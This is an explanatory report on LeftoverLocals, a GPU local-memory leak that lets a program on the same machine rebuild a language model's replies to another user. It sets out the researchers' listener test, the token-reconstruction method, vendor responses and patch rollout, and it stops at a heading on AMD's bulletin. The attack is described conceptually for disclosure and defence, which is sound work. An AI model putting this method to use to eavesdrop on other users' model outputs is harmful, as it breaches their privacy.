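# The Coordinated Disclosure of LeftoverLocals and the GPU Vendors' Responses

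## What is LeftoverLocals, and which GPUs did it affect?

LeftoverLocals is a security flaw in graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that run many calculations in parallel and perform most of the computation for AI models. The flaw lets one program read data that another has left in local memory, a small, fast store inside the chip. That data can include enough of a language model's calculations to rebuild its reply to another user. LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination Technologies. The public catalogue of software and hardware flaws lists it as CVE-2023-4969.

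Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits and an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found the flaw in the summer of 2023. He wrote up the research with Heidy Khlaaf, then the company's engineering director for AI assurance. They reported the flaw privately to the chip makers, then published it in a blog post, *LeftoverLocals*, in January 2024 and later turned the post into a paper.

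### How data stays behind

A GPU consists of compute units, each a cluster of simple cores. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card for desktop computers, has 84 compute units, while Qualcomm's Adreno 740, a phone GPU, has 8. All compute units share the GPU's main memory, which is large but slow. Each also has its own local memory, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes (KB), which its cores can read much faster. Programs have to manage this local memory themselves. They copy in the numbers they will use repeatedly, work on them there, and write the results back to main memory. Introductory GPU programming courses teach this technique, and much GPU software relies on it.

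GPUs run short programs called kernels, which are unrelated to operating system kernels. Each kernel does one job, such as multiplying two matrices, and an application launches many of them in sequence. In a neural network, each layer is typically its own kernel. When two applications share a GPU, the chip generally finishes one kernel before starting the next, which may belong to a different application or user.

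The leak happens at that handover. The programming standards don't guarantee that local memory keeps its contents after a kernel ends, but they don't require anyone to erase them either, and on the affected GPUs the contents often stayed. When they did, a kernel that read local memory before writing to it got the previous kernel's data. AMD's security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, also attributes the leak to "insufficient clearing of GPU memory". The paper *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) argues that such a leak also violates the specification of Vulkan, a programming interface that most GPU makers support. Under that specification, a GPU's software must not undermine an operating system's guarantees about which processes can see each other's memory.

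To find out which GPUs leaked, the researchers wrote two test programs that run as separate processes. The writer repeatedly fills local memory with a chosen value (123 in their example). The listener repeatedly copies out the contents of local memory before storing anything there itself, and checks the copy for that value. On a server, the two programs can belong to different users or be in different containers, the isolated environments in which server software often runs. On a phone, they are two apps, and the tester switches between them. If the listener reliably finds the writer's value, the GPU leaks. A positive result is hard to dispute because a memory full of the chosen value has no other likely source.

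### Rebuilding a language model's reply

Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated the leak on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on personal computers. They ran a model with 7 billion parameters on the Radeon RX 7900 XT. The card has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total, and the listener could take all of it at each reading. The model has about 33 layers, and 33 readings of 5.5 MB make the 181 MB that the researchers report leaking per query. By that arithmetic, a "query" is one pass through the model, which produces one token (a word or part of one). To follow a whole reply, the attacker has to keep reading until the model finishes answering.

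Even 181 MB is a small part of the data in the computation, since many single layers have hundreds of megabytes of inputs and weights (the numbers fixed in training). Over one pass the attacker can collect about 80 MB of weights, which is enough to recognise which published model the victim is running and then download the full model from a public site. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed that identifying the model would be straightforward.

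The attacker then needs only the model's last layer, where a single multiplication produces the next token. The layer's weights, about 128 MB, are too large to steal from local memory, but the attacker already has them from the download. The other input, a list of 4,096 numbers, fits entirely in local memory. With both inputs, the attacker can repeat the multiplication and get the victim's token.

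The copied reply had mistakes but was still easy to follow. Tokens were repeated or missing when the listener ran on the GPU at the wrong moment. Sometimes a related word replaced the right one. In one run, the attacker's screen showed "Facebook" in a passage about companies such as Google and Amazon.

The demonstration depended on a change to the victim's software. The llama.cpp routine that multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers kept partial results in local memory, but the attack needed the list itself. The researchers replaced that routine with their own, which they considered closer to normal practice in GPU programming. They wrote that a more complex calculation would get the same result from the original routine, but they did not use it, for simplicity. The demonstration therefore shows that the memory leaks and that an attacker can recover a model's replies if its code follows the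 common pattern, but it does not show that the attack works on llama.cpp as people had it installed. The attack also requires the victim to use a model whose weights are public, which is usual for models on personal computers but rules out most commercial chatbots.

### What an attacker needs

To exploit LeftoverLocals, an attacker must already have a program running on the same machine while the victim is using the GPU. The program needs only ordinary access to a GPU programming interface, which usually requires no special privileges. According to Trail of Bits, the necessary GPU code takes fewer than ten lines. Victims have almost no way to notice the attack, because systems neither check nor log this kind of read.

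LeftoverLocals scores 6.5, or medium, on the standard ten-point severity scale. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), an entry in the Linux distributor's security database, lists it as a local attack of low complexity that needs few privileges and no action by the victim. The potential loss of confidentiality is high, but the attacker cannot alter data or disable the device. The score was still 6.5 when the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE last modified its own record, *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), in June 2025.

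The number of people exposed depends on where strangers' programs share a GPU. The researchers observed the leak on Linux servers with several users and on Windows and Mac desktops, including between containers. Their paper had no conclusive evidence about the cloud, but they thought large providers such as Amazon and Microsoft were unlikely to let customers share a GPU. Where sharing did occur, they thought the provider might divide the chip physically so that customers had no local memory in common. In slides for a conference talk later that year, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) stated that the two companies do not allow such sharing. Exposure in the cloud would then depend on the smaller firms that rent out GPUs, each with its own policies.

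On phones, the researchers could not get an app to use the GPU while it was in the background. The attack worked when two apps ran side by side on the screen, or when the user switched quickly between them. The researchers found no definitive documentation of what else phones allow.

Browsers appeared safe from LeftoverLocals. Web pages can run GPU code through an interface called WebGPU, but the browser sets local memory to a starting value before a page's code can read it, and checks that the code stays within its own part of memory. The researchers wrote a WebGPU version of the listener, and it returned only zeros, even on devices that leaked by other routes. They worried that a bug in the browser's compiler, which translates a page's GPU code for the chip, might let an attacker past those checks. Other researchers have since looked for such bugs. *DarthShader* (2024) presents a tool that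 feeds generated programs to browsers' WebGPU compilers to expose memory errors. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026) reports that Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari all now offer WebGPU, so the browser's protections matter to more people than before.

### Results by device

In 2023, Sorensen and Khlaaf ran the writer and listener on GPUs from seven makers. They used Vulkan, OpenCL (another cross-vendor interface), and Apple's Metal.

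| GPU maker | Devices tested | Interface | What the listener read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Metal | The writer's value |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Vulkan; also OpenCL on the 7900 XT | The writer's value |
| Qualcomm | OnePlus 11, OnePlus 5T | Vulkan | The writer's value |
| Arm | Galaxy Tab A, Pixel 6, Pixel 7 | Vulkan | Other non-zero data |
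| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Vulkan, OpenCL | Only zeros |
| Intel | NUC mini-computer (NUC10i5FNK) | Vulkan, OpenCL | Only zeros |
| Imagination | Motorola phone (PowerVR GE8320) | Vulkan | Only zeros |

In the text of the paper the researchers count 11 devices, but their tables list 14, of which eight leaked. (They label the two OnePlus phones "HTC 1+".)

NVIDIA, whose GPUs dominate machine learning, told CERT/CC that it had investigated and found its products unaffected. CERT/CC is the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed the report to vendors. The zeros from the RTX 4070 are consistent with NVIDIA's finding. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that NVIDIA may have learned from earlier research on its chips. *CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) reported much the same experiment on two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 and a GeForce GT 640. One process filled local memory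 with a sequence of numbers, and a second process recovered all of them, in order. This worked until the first process was about to exit, when NVIDIA's software wiped the memory. NVIDIA has not confirmed that this work led to a change.

Its statement covers only LeftoverLocals. On the day that flaw became public, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024), in *Whispering Pixels*, reported leftover data in another part of the chip, the registers, which hold the numbers a core is currently working on. They found it on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA, and they too reconstructed the output of language models. The NVIDIA leak was the narrowest because it exposed only values that a program had just written to memory.

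On the three devices with Arm's Mali GPUs, the listener found non-zero data but never the writer's value. Arm analysed the test program and its output and concluded that the data came from memory reuse within a single process, not from a leak between processes. The absence of the writer's value is consistent with this. The explanation is Arm's own, though the researchers also could not trace the data to another process.

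Intel did not reply to the researchers. CERT/CC lists Intel as not affected but includes no statement from the company. The researchers write that they tested two Intel GPUs, but their tables show only one Intel machine, tested through two interfaces.

An earlier fix may explain the zeros on that machine, although Sorensen and Khlaaf do not make the connection. In January 2020, Intel (2020) issued an advisory and new drivers for a data leak in the graphics built into its processors, up to and including the tenth generation, which the NUC uses. According to an account on sec.today, the leak occurred because local memory and registers kept their contents when the GPU switched between programs. Abodunrin, in *[PATCH] drm/i915/gen9*, submitted Intel's fix for Linux, which has the driver clear leftover state at every switch.

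Finding no leak on one device does not show that all of a company's GPUs are unaffected, because each test covers a single chip with a particular driver and interface, and companies change all of these from one product to the next. The only Imagination device in the table returned only zeros, but Google later found the leak on other Imagination GPUs. The table also lists only one device each from NVIDIA and Intel. For the rest of their GPUs, the evidence is NVIDIA's own statement and, for Intel, an entry in a list.

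### What a fix has to do

A GPU must clear local memory after one kernel ends and before any other kernel can start. Mesa, an open-source driver for AMD cards, already wiped local memory when the researchers examined it, but it used a separate kernel to do this, so a listener waiting in the queue could run before the wipe. Sorensen and Khlaaf conclude that the computation and the wipe have to form one step that nothing can interrupt.

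Application developers can do this themselves by ending every kernel that uses local memory with instructions to overwrite it with zeros. Di Pietro and colleagues tried this in 2013 on a simple program that adds two lists of numbers. It took an extra 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla card and 1.66 on the GeForce, which they considered too little to matter. The delay could add up for a language model, because one with 33 layers runs at least 33 kernels for every token. At the GeForce's rate, that would add about 55 milliseconds per token, though newer cards are presumably faster.

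The greater difficulty is modifying the GPU kernels, which developers who build on machine-learning frameworks seldom write themselves. The kernels belong to libraries that specialists have tuned for speed, and it is hard to identify which ones use local memory and harder to alter them safely. Some tools generate kernels automatically and give the programmer no control over the details. If a developer does add instructions to clear local memory, the compiler may remove them because nothing later in the kernel reads the zeros. Checking for this requires examining the compiled GPU program, which systems rarely store as a separate file and which few tools can analyze.

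A careful developer would also protect only their own application. Users would have to rely on every other program that handles their data to do the same, and they have no practical way to check. They can avoid sharing a GPU with people they do not trust, which helps on a server but does little on a phone with many apps. Both research teams wanted the problem fixed in the driver or the hardware, which for most users meant waiting for the GPU makers.

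## How was the disclosure run?

Sorensen and Khlaaf went through CERT/CC instead of approaching each GPU maker separately. Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023, and CERT/CC passed it on to the companies and coordinated a common publication date. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC's handbook, traces this kind of work back to the centre's founding in 1988.

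### What a coordinator does

A coordinator acts as a go-between for the people who find a flaw and the vendors that have to fix it. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC first tries to verify a report and then decides whether to take it on. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff lack the time. If it accepts a report, it contacts the vendors, invites statements from them, and starts planning a public notice. It publishes the statements even when a vendor disagrees with its assessment.

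The researchers needed help coordinating the disclosure because LeftoverLocals involved at least seven GPU makers. Researchers can often manage without such help when they find a flaw in one company's product. Here, they had tested only a few devices from each maker, so they could not know who else had the problem. The companies also needed to stay silent until the same day, because if one had announced its fix early, attackers could have worked out the flaw and used it against the other makers' chips.

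### Setting the embargo

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default embargo of 45 days from the first report, after which the centre publishes whether or not the vendors have a fix. The centre considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and thinks a shorter one would not help. But it will not wait until every vendor is ready, because researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often go public themselves to force vendors to act. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system.

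By default, the LeftoverLocals embargo would have ended on 23 October 2023. CERT/CC instead first set a preliminary date of 11 December, 91 days after it acknowledged the report. Neither CERT/CC nor the researchers have explained the choice. The period is close to the 90 days that Sorensen and Khlaaf call the usual deadline in their conference slides. The leak also raised questions about the Vulkan standard, which could plausibly have qualified it for extra time.

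Sorensen and Khlaaf published the following timeline with the flaw (the day counts are added here).

| Date | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2023 | 0 | Trail of Bits reports the flaw to CERT/CC |
| 11 September | 3 | CERT/CC acknowledges the report and begins contacting vendors, with a preliminary publication date of 11 December |
| 14 September | 6 | AMD acknowledges the report |
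| 15 September | 7 | Qualcomm acknowledges the report |
| 22 September | 14 | The Khronos Group and the OpenCL working group receive the report |
| 29 September | 21 | NVIDIA replies that its products are unaffected |
| 22 November | 75 | Trail of Bits extends the embargo to 16 January |
| 11 January 2024 | 125 | The researchers learn of a Qualcomm patch and of Google's coming ChromeOS update |
| 13 January | 127 | Apple confirms fixes in two series of processors |
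| 14 January | 128 | Google reports the leak on some Imagination GPUs |
| 16 January | 130 | The embargo ends, and Trail of Bits and CERT/CC publish |

Trail of Bits granted the 36-day extension because vendors it did not name had asked for more time. The embargo lasted 130 days in total, nearly three times CERT/CC's default.

Sorensen and Khlaaf write that vendors had 125 days, but they don't say when the count begins. Counting back from publication gives 13 September, when CERT/CC was still contacting vendors and one day before AMD's acknowledgement. The notices of 11 January also came 125 days after the report, so the researchers may have calculated the figure that day.

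CERT/CC's table of vendor responses gives some idea of which vendors needed the extra time. The copy in Vulners, a vulnerability database, lacks the vendors' names, but statements in several rows identify them. All six vendors listed as "not affected" had stated their position by 5 December, before the original deadline. Four of the five listed as "affected" have statement dates in January. These dates evidently show when a vendor stated its status, not when it first acknowledged the report, since AMD acknowledged it in September.

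By publication day, Qualcomm, Imagination and Google had fixes for at least some devices. AMD was still investigating what to do.

### Bringing in Google, Microsoft and Khronos

According to the dates in the Vulners copy, CERT/CC had notified seven vendors by 11 September and 29 by 5 October. It notified two more in the last week before publication, for a total of 31. Apple was among the first three, with a notice dated 8 September, but did not respond until January.

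The group gradually grew to include software companies such as Google and Microsoft. Their operating systems run on other companies' GPUs, so a leak in the chip can undermine the software's privacy protections. According to Sorensen and Khlaaf, including these companies helped show how the flaw affected privacy requirements and different stages of the machine-learning supply chain.

Google reported only two days before publication that Imagination's GPUs also had the leak, which the researchers' own test had missed. The Vulners copy dates CERT/CC's notice to Imagination to the same day, 14 January. Yet Imagination had supplied a fix to its customers in December, and the researchers count it among the companies involved in the process since September. Nobody has published how Imagination first learned of the flaw. It may have learned of it through Khronos, which put the researchers in touch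 with several affected vendors.

Sorensen and Khlaaf included the Khronos Group, the industry consortium that maintains the OpenCL and Vulkan standards, because they believed the leak broke a Vulkan rule. Under that rule, an operating system's guarantees that processes' memory is kept separate "must not be violated by a Vulkan implementation for any memory allocation". Only their AMD and Qualcomm results are relevant to this rule, since they tested Apple's devices through Metal.

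The Vulkan rule also depends on what the operating system guarantees, and Microsoft's response leaves this unclear for Windows. On 15 November, the company told CERT/CC that it considered the behaviour "to be by design" and had closed the case. It gave no reasons and did not deny that the leak happens. Microsoft may have meant that Windows makes no promise about a GPU's local memory, in which case a leak might not break the rule. It may also have meant that Windows leaves clearing that memory to the GPU makers' drivers. CERT/CC lists Microsoft as unaffected, but Sorensen and Khlaaf had observed the leak on an AMD card under Windows 11, so Windows users were not necessarily safe.

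Khronos supported the research but took no position on the alleged violation. In a statement released before publication, its president, Neil Trevett, wrote that Khronos had worked with the researchers for several months to make sure that companies implementing its standards knew of the problem and could act on it. He added that Khronos was "exploring additional actions" on its specifications, on the conformance tests that check whether products follow them, and on cooperation with platform vendors. He did not describe these actions or give dates.

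Sorensen, one of the researchers, had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019, sponsored by Google. He took part in its technical group on memory models, the rules for how reads and writes behave in parallel programs. He disclosed this in the post that announced the flaw. His membership may help explain why he looked to Khronos's specifications for part of the remedy. It matters less for the test results, because the researchers released their code and anyone with an affected device could repeat the tests.

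### What the public records list

CERT/CC published its note, *GPU kernel implementations susceptible to memory leak*, at 16:59 UTC on 16 January. The CVE entry followed two minutes later. The note's text lists AMD, Apple and Qualcomm as affected, but the machine-readable version that CERT/CC issues for security software has a different vendor list.

In that file, CERT/CC marks five vendors as affected: AMD, Apple, Imagination, the Android Open Source Project and Red Hat. At least one of them, the Linux distributor Red Hat, is listed because of another company's chips. On its page about the flaw, Red Hat describes it as AMD's and passes on AMD's advice to update the driver. The Android project, which maintains the core software of Android phones, has no published statement explaining its status.

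The six unaffected vendors are NVIDIA, Intel, Arm, Microsoft, Adobe and "Vivante Health". The last is presumably a mistake for Vivante, a brand of GPUs for embedded devices.

The file lists Google without a status and omits Qualcomm, probably because of how CERT/CC compiles it. It contains twelve vendors, and exactly twelve of the 31 vendors in the Vulners copy have a statement date, so the file seems to include only vendors that submitted a response through CERT/CC's system. Qualcomm acknowledged the report and later sent the researchers a comment, but it may never have submitted a status. Google probably responded but left its status as "unknown", which the file cannot show because its format allows only "affected" and "not affected".

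The file includes Imagination, but the text of CERT/CC's note names only the other three GPU makers. CERT/CC revised the note on 17 January, the date of Imagination's statement, but did not add Imagination to the text.

The CVE entry names none of the four. CERT/CC prefers vendors to assign CVE numbers for their own products, but assigns them itself when a flaw involves several vendors and responsibility is unclear. It reserved this number on 14 September 2023. A copy of the entry at GCVE (2024), another vulnerability database, shows that CERT/CC listed two affected products, OpenCL 3.0.11 and Vulkan 1.3.224. Both are versions of standards from Khronos, which does not make GPUs.

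The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds product lists to CVE entries, supplied some of the missing names. It lists Imagination's driver development kit (DDK) up to version 23.2 and many AMD graphics cards and processors. A summary of that list by the security company SentinelOne includes no Apple or Qualcomm products.

| Company | Affected in the text of CERT/CC's note | Affected in CERT/CC's vendor file | In CERT/CC's CVE entry | In NVD's product list |
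|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apple | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qualcomm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Imagination | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Khronos | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The gaps matter to organisations that use software to check their devices against such lists. A search for Qualcomm products would have found nothing in any of the three, even though the company appears in the first sentence of CERT/CC's note. CERT/CC warns that its file identifies vendors rather than specific products, and refers readers to the vendors' own statements.

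### What the researchers asked for

In the slides for his 2024 talk at BSides San Francisco, a security conference, Sorensen wrote that the disclosure "went smoothly all things considered", given how many vendors took part. But he and Khlaaf wanted the industry to do more than patch one flaw. They knew of no common specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data, and no test suite that could check different makers' chips for even simple leaks.

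Sorensen and Khlaaf trace this to the GPU's origins in computer graphics, where speed mattered most and security flaws had rarely had serious consequences. GPU makers changed their designs often and published little documentation. They write that NVIDIA documents its GPU instruction sets in a few short tables, while the documentation for ordinary processors' instruction sets fills volumes.

The researchers called first for a detailed threat model describing what data GPUs process and how an attacker might access it. Their own attack targeted only a language model, but they expected that other attacks could target image processing and scientific computing, which also use local memory.

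They also wanted the industry to work out which part of the system should provide each protection, and to write that into specifications. For LeftoverLocals, the hardware, the driver or the compiler could each arrange for local memory to be cleared. Without a clear specification, developers may not know which memory holds their data. The researchers give the example of dynamic caching, a feature of newer Apple GPUs. Apple has not made clear whether this feature uses local memory for other purposes, so a program could be exposed even if its author did not choose to use local memory.

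The remaining request was for much more testing and auditing, and some of the resources for it already existed. Researchers can write a test once with Vulkan and run it on GPUs from many makers. Outsiders can examine ROCm, AMD's software for general computing on GPUs, and Khronos has groups working on specifications for safety-critical systems. In the conference slides, Sorensen and Khlaaf still listed where to specify and test GPU security as an open question. They had found a significant leak with a very simple method, and expected that there were "many more exploits to be found".

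## What did Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination and Google do?

All four companies had released some protection against LeftoverLocals by 18 January 2024, two days after the flaw became public. None of them published a full list of the devices their protection covered. Sorensen and Khlaaf report retesting only Apple devices, so the evidence that the other three companies' fixes work comes from the companies themselves.

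| Company | What it released | When | What the fix covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Fixes it did not describe | With its A17 and M3 processors, from September 2023 | Devices with those processors, and apparently one older iPad |
| Qualcomm | GPU firmware version 2.07 | 11 January 2024 | The Adreno 630 family |
| Imagination | DDK 23.3 | December 2023, to its customers | Devices whose makers adopt it |
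| Google | Two ChromeOS updates | 16 and 18 January 2024 | "Impacted platforms", which it did not name |

### Apple

The researchers tried several times to reach Apple through CERT/CC and got their first reply on 13 January 2024. The summary and timeline in their post both include the reply, but between them the researchers wrote that Apple "did not respond or engage with us regarding the disclosure". They probably wrote that sentence before the reply came and forgot to change it. In the paper, dated 1 February, Sorensen and Khlaaf added "until three days before the embargo ended".

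Apple's public position consists of two sentences in CERT/CC's file, one thanking the researchers and the other stating that fixes "shipped with the M3 and A17 processors". Crouse (2024) reports in *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* that when a reporter for the news site TechRepublic asked for more detail, Apple sent a prewritten statement that again thanked the researchers.

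Apple did not say whether the fix is in the chips or in the software that came with them. The first phones with an A17, the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, went on sale on 22 September 2023, two weeks after Trail of Bits reported the flaw, which is too little time to redesign a chip. If the fix is in the hardware, Apple either knew of the leak before the report or happened to remove it while changing the GPU for other reasons. An accidental fix is plausible because the A17 and M3 introduced dynamic caching, which changes how the GPU allocates local memory. Apple would have had time for a software fix, at least for the M3 computers that followed in November.

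The researchers had repeated their test on 10 January, before they heard from Apple. The third-generation iPad Air, which has an A12 processor, had leaked in 2023 but now appeared to be patched. The MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked. An iPhone 15 did not appear to leak, but the researchers do not specify the model. The result would support Apple's statement only if the phone was a Pro, which has the A17, because the statement does not cover the A16 in the standard models.

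The iPad had the same chip in both tests, so a software update had probably stopped the leak. Apple had apparently fixed a processor several years older than the A17 without telling CERT/CC.

It is harder to explain why the newer M2 still leaked. Apple may have changed the iPad's operating system but not the Mac's, or fixed some generations of GPU but not others. Retesting the iPhone 12 Pro, which also leaked in 2023, would have helped separate these explanations, because the phone runs much the same software as the iPad on a newer chip. The researchers report no such test, and they do not give the software versions they used in January. The MacBook ran macOS 13.4.1 in 2023, and if nobody had updated it since, the new result would not show whether Apple's latest software still leaked.

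These statements and tests do not establish whether most older Apple devices are still vulnerable. Apple's statement to CERT/CC does not mention the M1, the M2 or any iPhone processor before the A17, and the researchers report no test of an M1. Apple may have fixed other older devices without announcing it, as it seems to have done with the iPad, but their owners cannot tell from the statement.

### Qualcomm

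On 11 January 2024, Qualcomm released a firmware fix for one family of its Adreno GPUs. Sorensen and Khlaaf call it "Qualcomm firmware v2.07", but the version number refers to firmware for the Adreno 630 family rather than all Qualcomm firmware. FSTEC's *BDU:2024-00388* (2024), a record in Russia's state vulnerability database, lists firmware for the "Adreno a630" as affected before version 2.07.

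Firmware for other Adreno GPUs has its own numbering, so a higher number on another Qualcomm device does not mean that the device has the fix. Akhil Oommen, the Qualcomm engineer who posted the January fix, also submitted files for the QCM6490 chip, and he writes in *qcom* that their versions range from 0.09 to 3.01.0B.

The Adreno 630 is the GPU in the Snapdragon 845, which phone makers used widely in 2018. When Dechesne (2019) first offered the family's firmware for Linux in *qcom*, he took the files from Qualcomm's package for a Snapdragon 845 development board. SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via ‘LeftoverLocals’* also describes the January release as a fix for devices with that chip.

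Neither of the phones that leaked in the researchers' tests has a Snapdragon 845, so the January firmware does not cover them. The OnePlus 5T has a Snapdragon 835 with an Adreno 540 GPU, and the OnePlus 11 has a Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 with an Adreno 740. The researchers report no test of a Snapdragon 845, so their results cannot show whether the new firmware stops the leak.

In its comment to the researchers, Qualcomm praised their use of coordinated disclosure and wrote that it was "in the process of providing security updates to our customers". A spokesperson told SC Media that more patches were in progress. Qualcomm named no chips or dates in either statement, so it is unclear whether the two OnePlus phones later received a fix. Yet FSTEC's record, last updated on 18 January, already lists the flaw as fixed.

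### How Qualcomm's fixes reach users

The "customers" in Qualcomm's comment are the companies that build its chips into phones and other devices. Qualcomm also writes its security bulletins for them. Its *August 2023 Security Bulletin* (2023), for example, is meant to help customers add security updates to "launched or upcoming devices". Qualcomm can write the fix, but the phone maker has to add it to its own version of Android, test the result and send it out, and the owner then has to install it. This is why Qualcomm advised users to apply updates from their device makers.

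The process can stop at any of these steps, most likely for old phones. OnePlus launched the 5T in 2017, six years before the flaw became public. Even if Qualcomm produced a fix for its Snapdragon 835 chip, owners would have needed OnePlus to still be issuing updates for the phone.

On Linux, much of the process happens in public. Chip makers submit firmware to a shared collection called linux-firmware, and each Linux distributor copies from it. The collection included Qualcomm's fix on the day of its release. Four days later, on 15 January, a maintainer added the fix to the openSUSE distribution, according to the change log in openSUSE's *Accepting request 1138829 from home:tiwai:branches:Kernel:HEAD* (2024).

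Both dates fall within the embargo, so anyone could download the fix before the flaw was public. The log describes the change only as an update to "the firmware for Adreno a630 family of GPUs". The firmware is a compiled file, so it would be hard to work out from it what Qualcomm had changed.

A fix in the shared firmware collection does not reach every device that could use it, because some projects keep their own copies. Stultz (2021), in *db845c*, manually copied a newer version of the Adreno firmware into the Android files for a Snapdragon 845 board because recent versions of Linux would not start properly with the old one. A security fix can be easier to overlook, since a device may keep working normally with the old firmware.

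Distributors also struggled to work out which update fixed LeftoverLocals. Debian's security tracker lists the firmware package in Debian 12 as vulnerable. Its maintainers judged the issue minor and left it open until someone identified the relevant changes. That package dates from February 2023, eleven months before Qualcomm's fix. Debian's firmware package includes files for the Adreno a630, according to a change log on Launchpad (2023), a site that hosts Linux packages. Qualcomm's fix was therefore relevant to Debian. FSTEC's record had linked to the fix since January 2024, but Debian's tracker refers only to AMD's bulletin and the researchers' post.

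The tracker lists the later package in Debian 13 as fixed. The first version with that status dates from June 2024, but the tracker does not mention Qualcomm's firmware, so that date does not show when Debian's users first received the firmware.

Ubuntu lists its whole firmware package as vulnerable, even though the version in Ubuntu 24.04 very probably contains Qualcomm's fix. That version is based on the shared collection as it stood in March 2024, two months after Qualcomm's firmware entered it. In July 2024, Ubuntu listed the package as "Vulnerable, fix deferred" in every release shown, with a note that it was waiting for more information from AMD. The package was still listed as affected in February 2026, when the open-source vulnerability database OSV last changed its copy of the data (OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2023-4969*, 2024).

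A single status for the whole package cannot show that only some companies' fixes have arrived, so someone with a Snapdragon 845 device would do better to check the Adreno firmware version.

### Imagination

Imagination's fixes pass through more companies than Qualcomm's before they reach devices, because Imagination licenses its GPU designs to chip makers, which sell their chips to device makers. Each chip maker also adapts Imagination's driver kit, the DDK, to its own products. Imagination told CERT/CC that it had fixed the leak in DDK 23.3 and had given that release to customers in December 2023. Customers therefore had the fix at least two weeks before Google reported the leak to the researchers. The researchers do not name the GPUs that Google tested.

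Imagination Technologies published its own notice on 16 January. It lists all DDK releases up to and including 23.2 as affected, and describes the flaw as letting an ordinary program read "uninitialised local data" from the GPU's local memory. Imagination fixed it by changing the firmware and the user-mode drivers, which run alongside ordinary programs. For every other flaw it listed between October 2023 and April 2024, Imagination changed the part of the driver software that runs inside the operating system, so a chip maker that updated only that part would have missed the LeftoverLocals fix.

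Imagination did not explain in the notice how the new software protects local memory, so readers cannot tell whether the GPU now clears the memory in the same uninterrupted step as the computation, as the researchers recommended. Imagination also did not mention separate patches for older DDK releases, so a chip maker using an older release would have had to move to 23.3 or adapt the fix itself.

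Imagination's notice lists DDK versions instead of GPU models, so it is a poor guide to which phones leaked. The Motorola phone in the researchers' tests ran Android 11, which came out in 2020, so its driver was almost certainly older than 23.3 and should have been affected according to the notice. But the listener read only zeros. Either that GPU does not leak despite its old software, or the test missed the leak.

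In a note to their results table, Sorensen and Khlaaf write that the affected Imagination devices "have subsequently been patched". They cite the release of DDK 23.3 to Imagination's customers as evidence. The release shows that a fix was available to chip makers, but not that any phone had received it.

Chip makers that adopted release 23.3 soon needed further fixes, because Imagination listed 13 other flaws affecting it between February and April 2024. One of them, from 22 February, resembles LeftoverLocals but involves main memory. On devices where the GPU shares this memory with the processor, a program could read sensitive data left in parts that the GPU was reusing. Imagination fixed the leak by clearing the memory before another program could use it.

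### Google

Google tested Imagination's GPUs. It also makes ChromeOS, the operating system of Chromebook laptops, and sends updates directly to users. On 11 January, it told the researchers that two ChromeOS releases with mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs would come out on 16 January.

The first release, for most Chromebooks, arrived on time. Google's *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (2024) is dated 16 January. Vulners' summary of the release, also titled *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (2024), gives the version as 120.0.6099.235 and lists a fix for CVE-2023-4969.

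The second was for the long-term support channel, which organisations use when they want fewer changes to their software. *Long Term Support Channel Update for ChromeOS* (Nallari, 2024) announced version 114.0.5735.347 on 18 January, two days after the researchers published their attack code. Chromebooks on that channel had no fix from Google during those two days. The practical risk was probably small, because an attacker would still have needed a program running on the same Chromebook.

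In the long-term support announcement, Google rated the fix "High", although the flaw's score in the public databases is medium. Google described the fix only as one for a "GPU Memory Leak on impacted platforms" and didn't say which Chromebooks were affected or what it had changed. Only the researchers' timeline connects the updates with AMD and Qualcomm.

The mitigation for Qualcomm may simply have been the new Adreno firmware. ChromeOS keeps its own copy of the linux-firmware collection, which includes *a630_sqe.fw*, one of the Adreno 630 files. There is no equally obvious candidate for AMD, which was still investigating possible mitigations when Google announced its plans. The timeline lists no ChromeOS mitigation for Imagination's GPUs, though Google had found the leak on some of them.

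CERT/CC's note does little to fill these gaps. It refers readers to information from Google, but the accompanying file contains no statement from the company. CERT/CC last updated the note a day before Google released the second ChromeOS update.

Google has less control over Android phones than over Chromebooks, because other manufacturers build and update their own versions of Android. The Google phones the researchers tested, the Pixel 6 and Pixel 7, have Arm GPUs, which need no fix if Arm's analysis is right. Android phones with Qualcomm or Imagination GPUs depend on their manufacturers to pass on the chip companies' fixes.

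## What did AMD do, and how long did it take?

AMD created an optional operating mode that keeps processes apart on the GPU and clears leftover data between them. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024 but did not announce it for its older Vega graphics on Windows until January 2026. The Radeon RX 7900 XT, the card in the researchers' demonstration, received the mode on Windows 636 days after Trail of Bits reported the flaw. Even with the new driver, the mode stays off until an administrator turns it on.

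### The bulletin and its revisions

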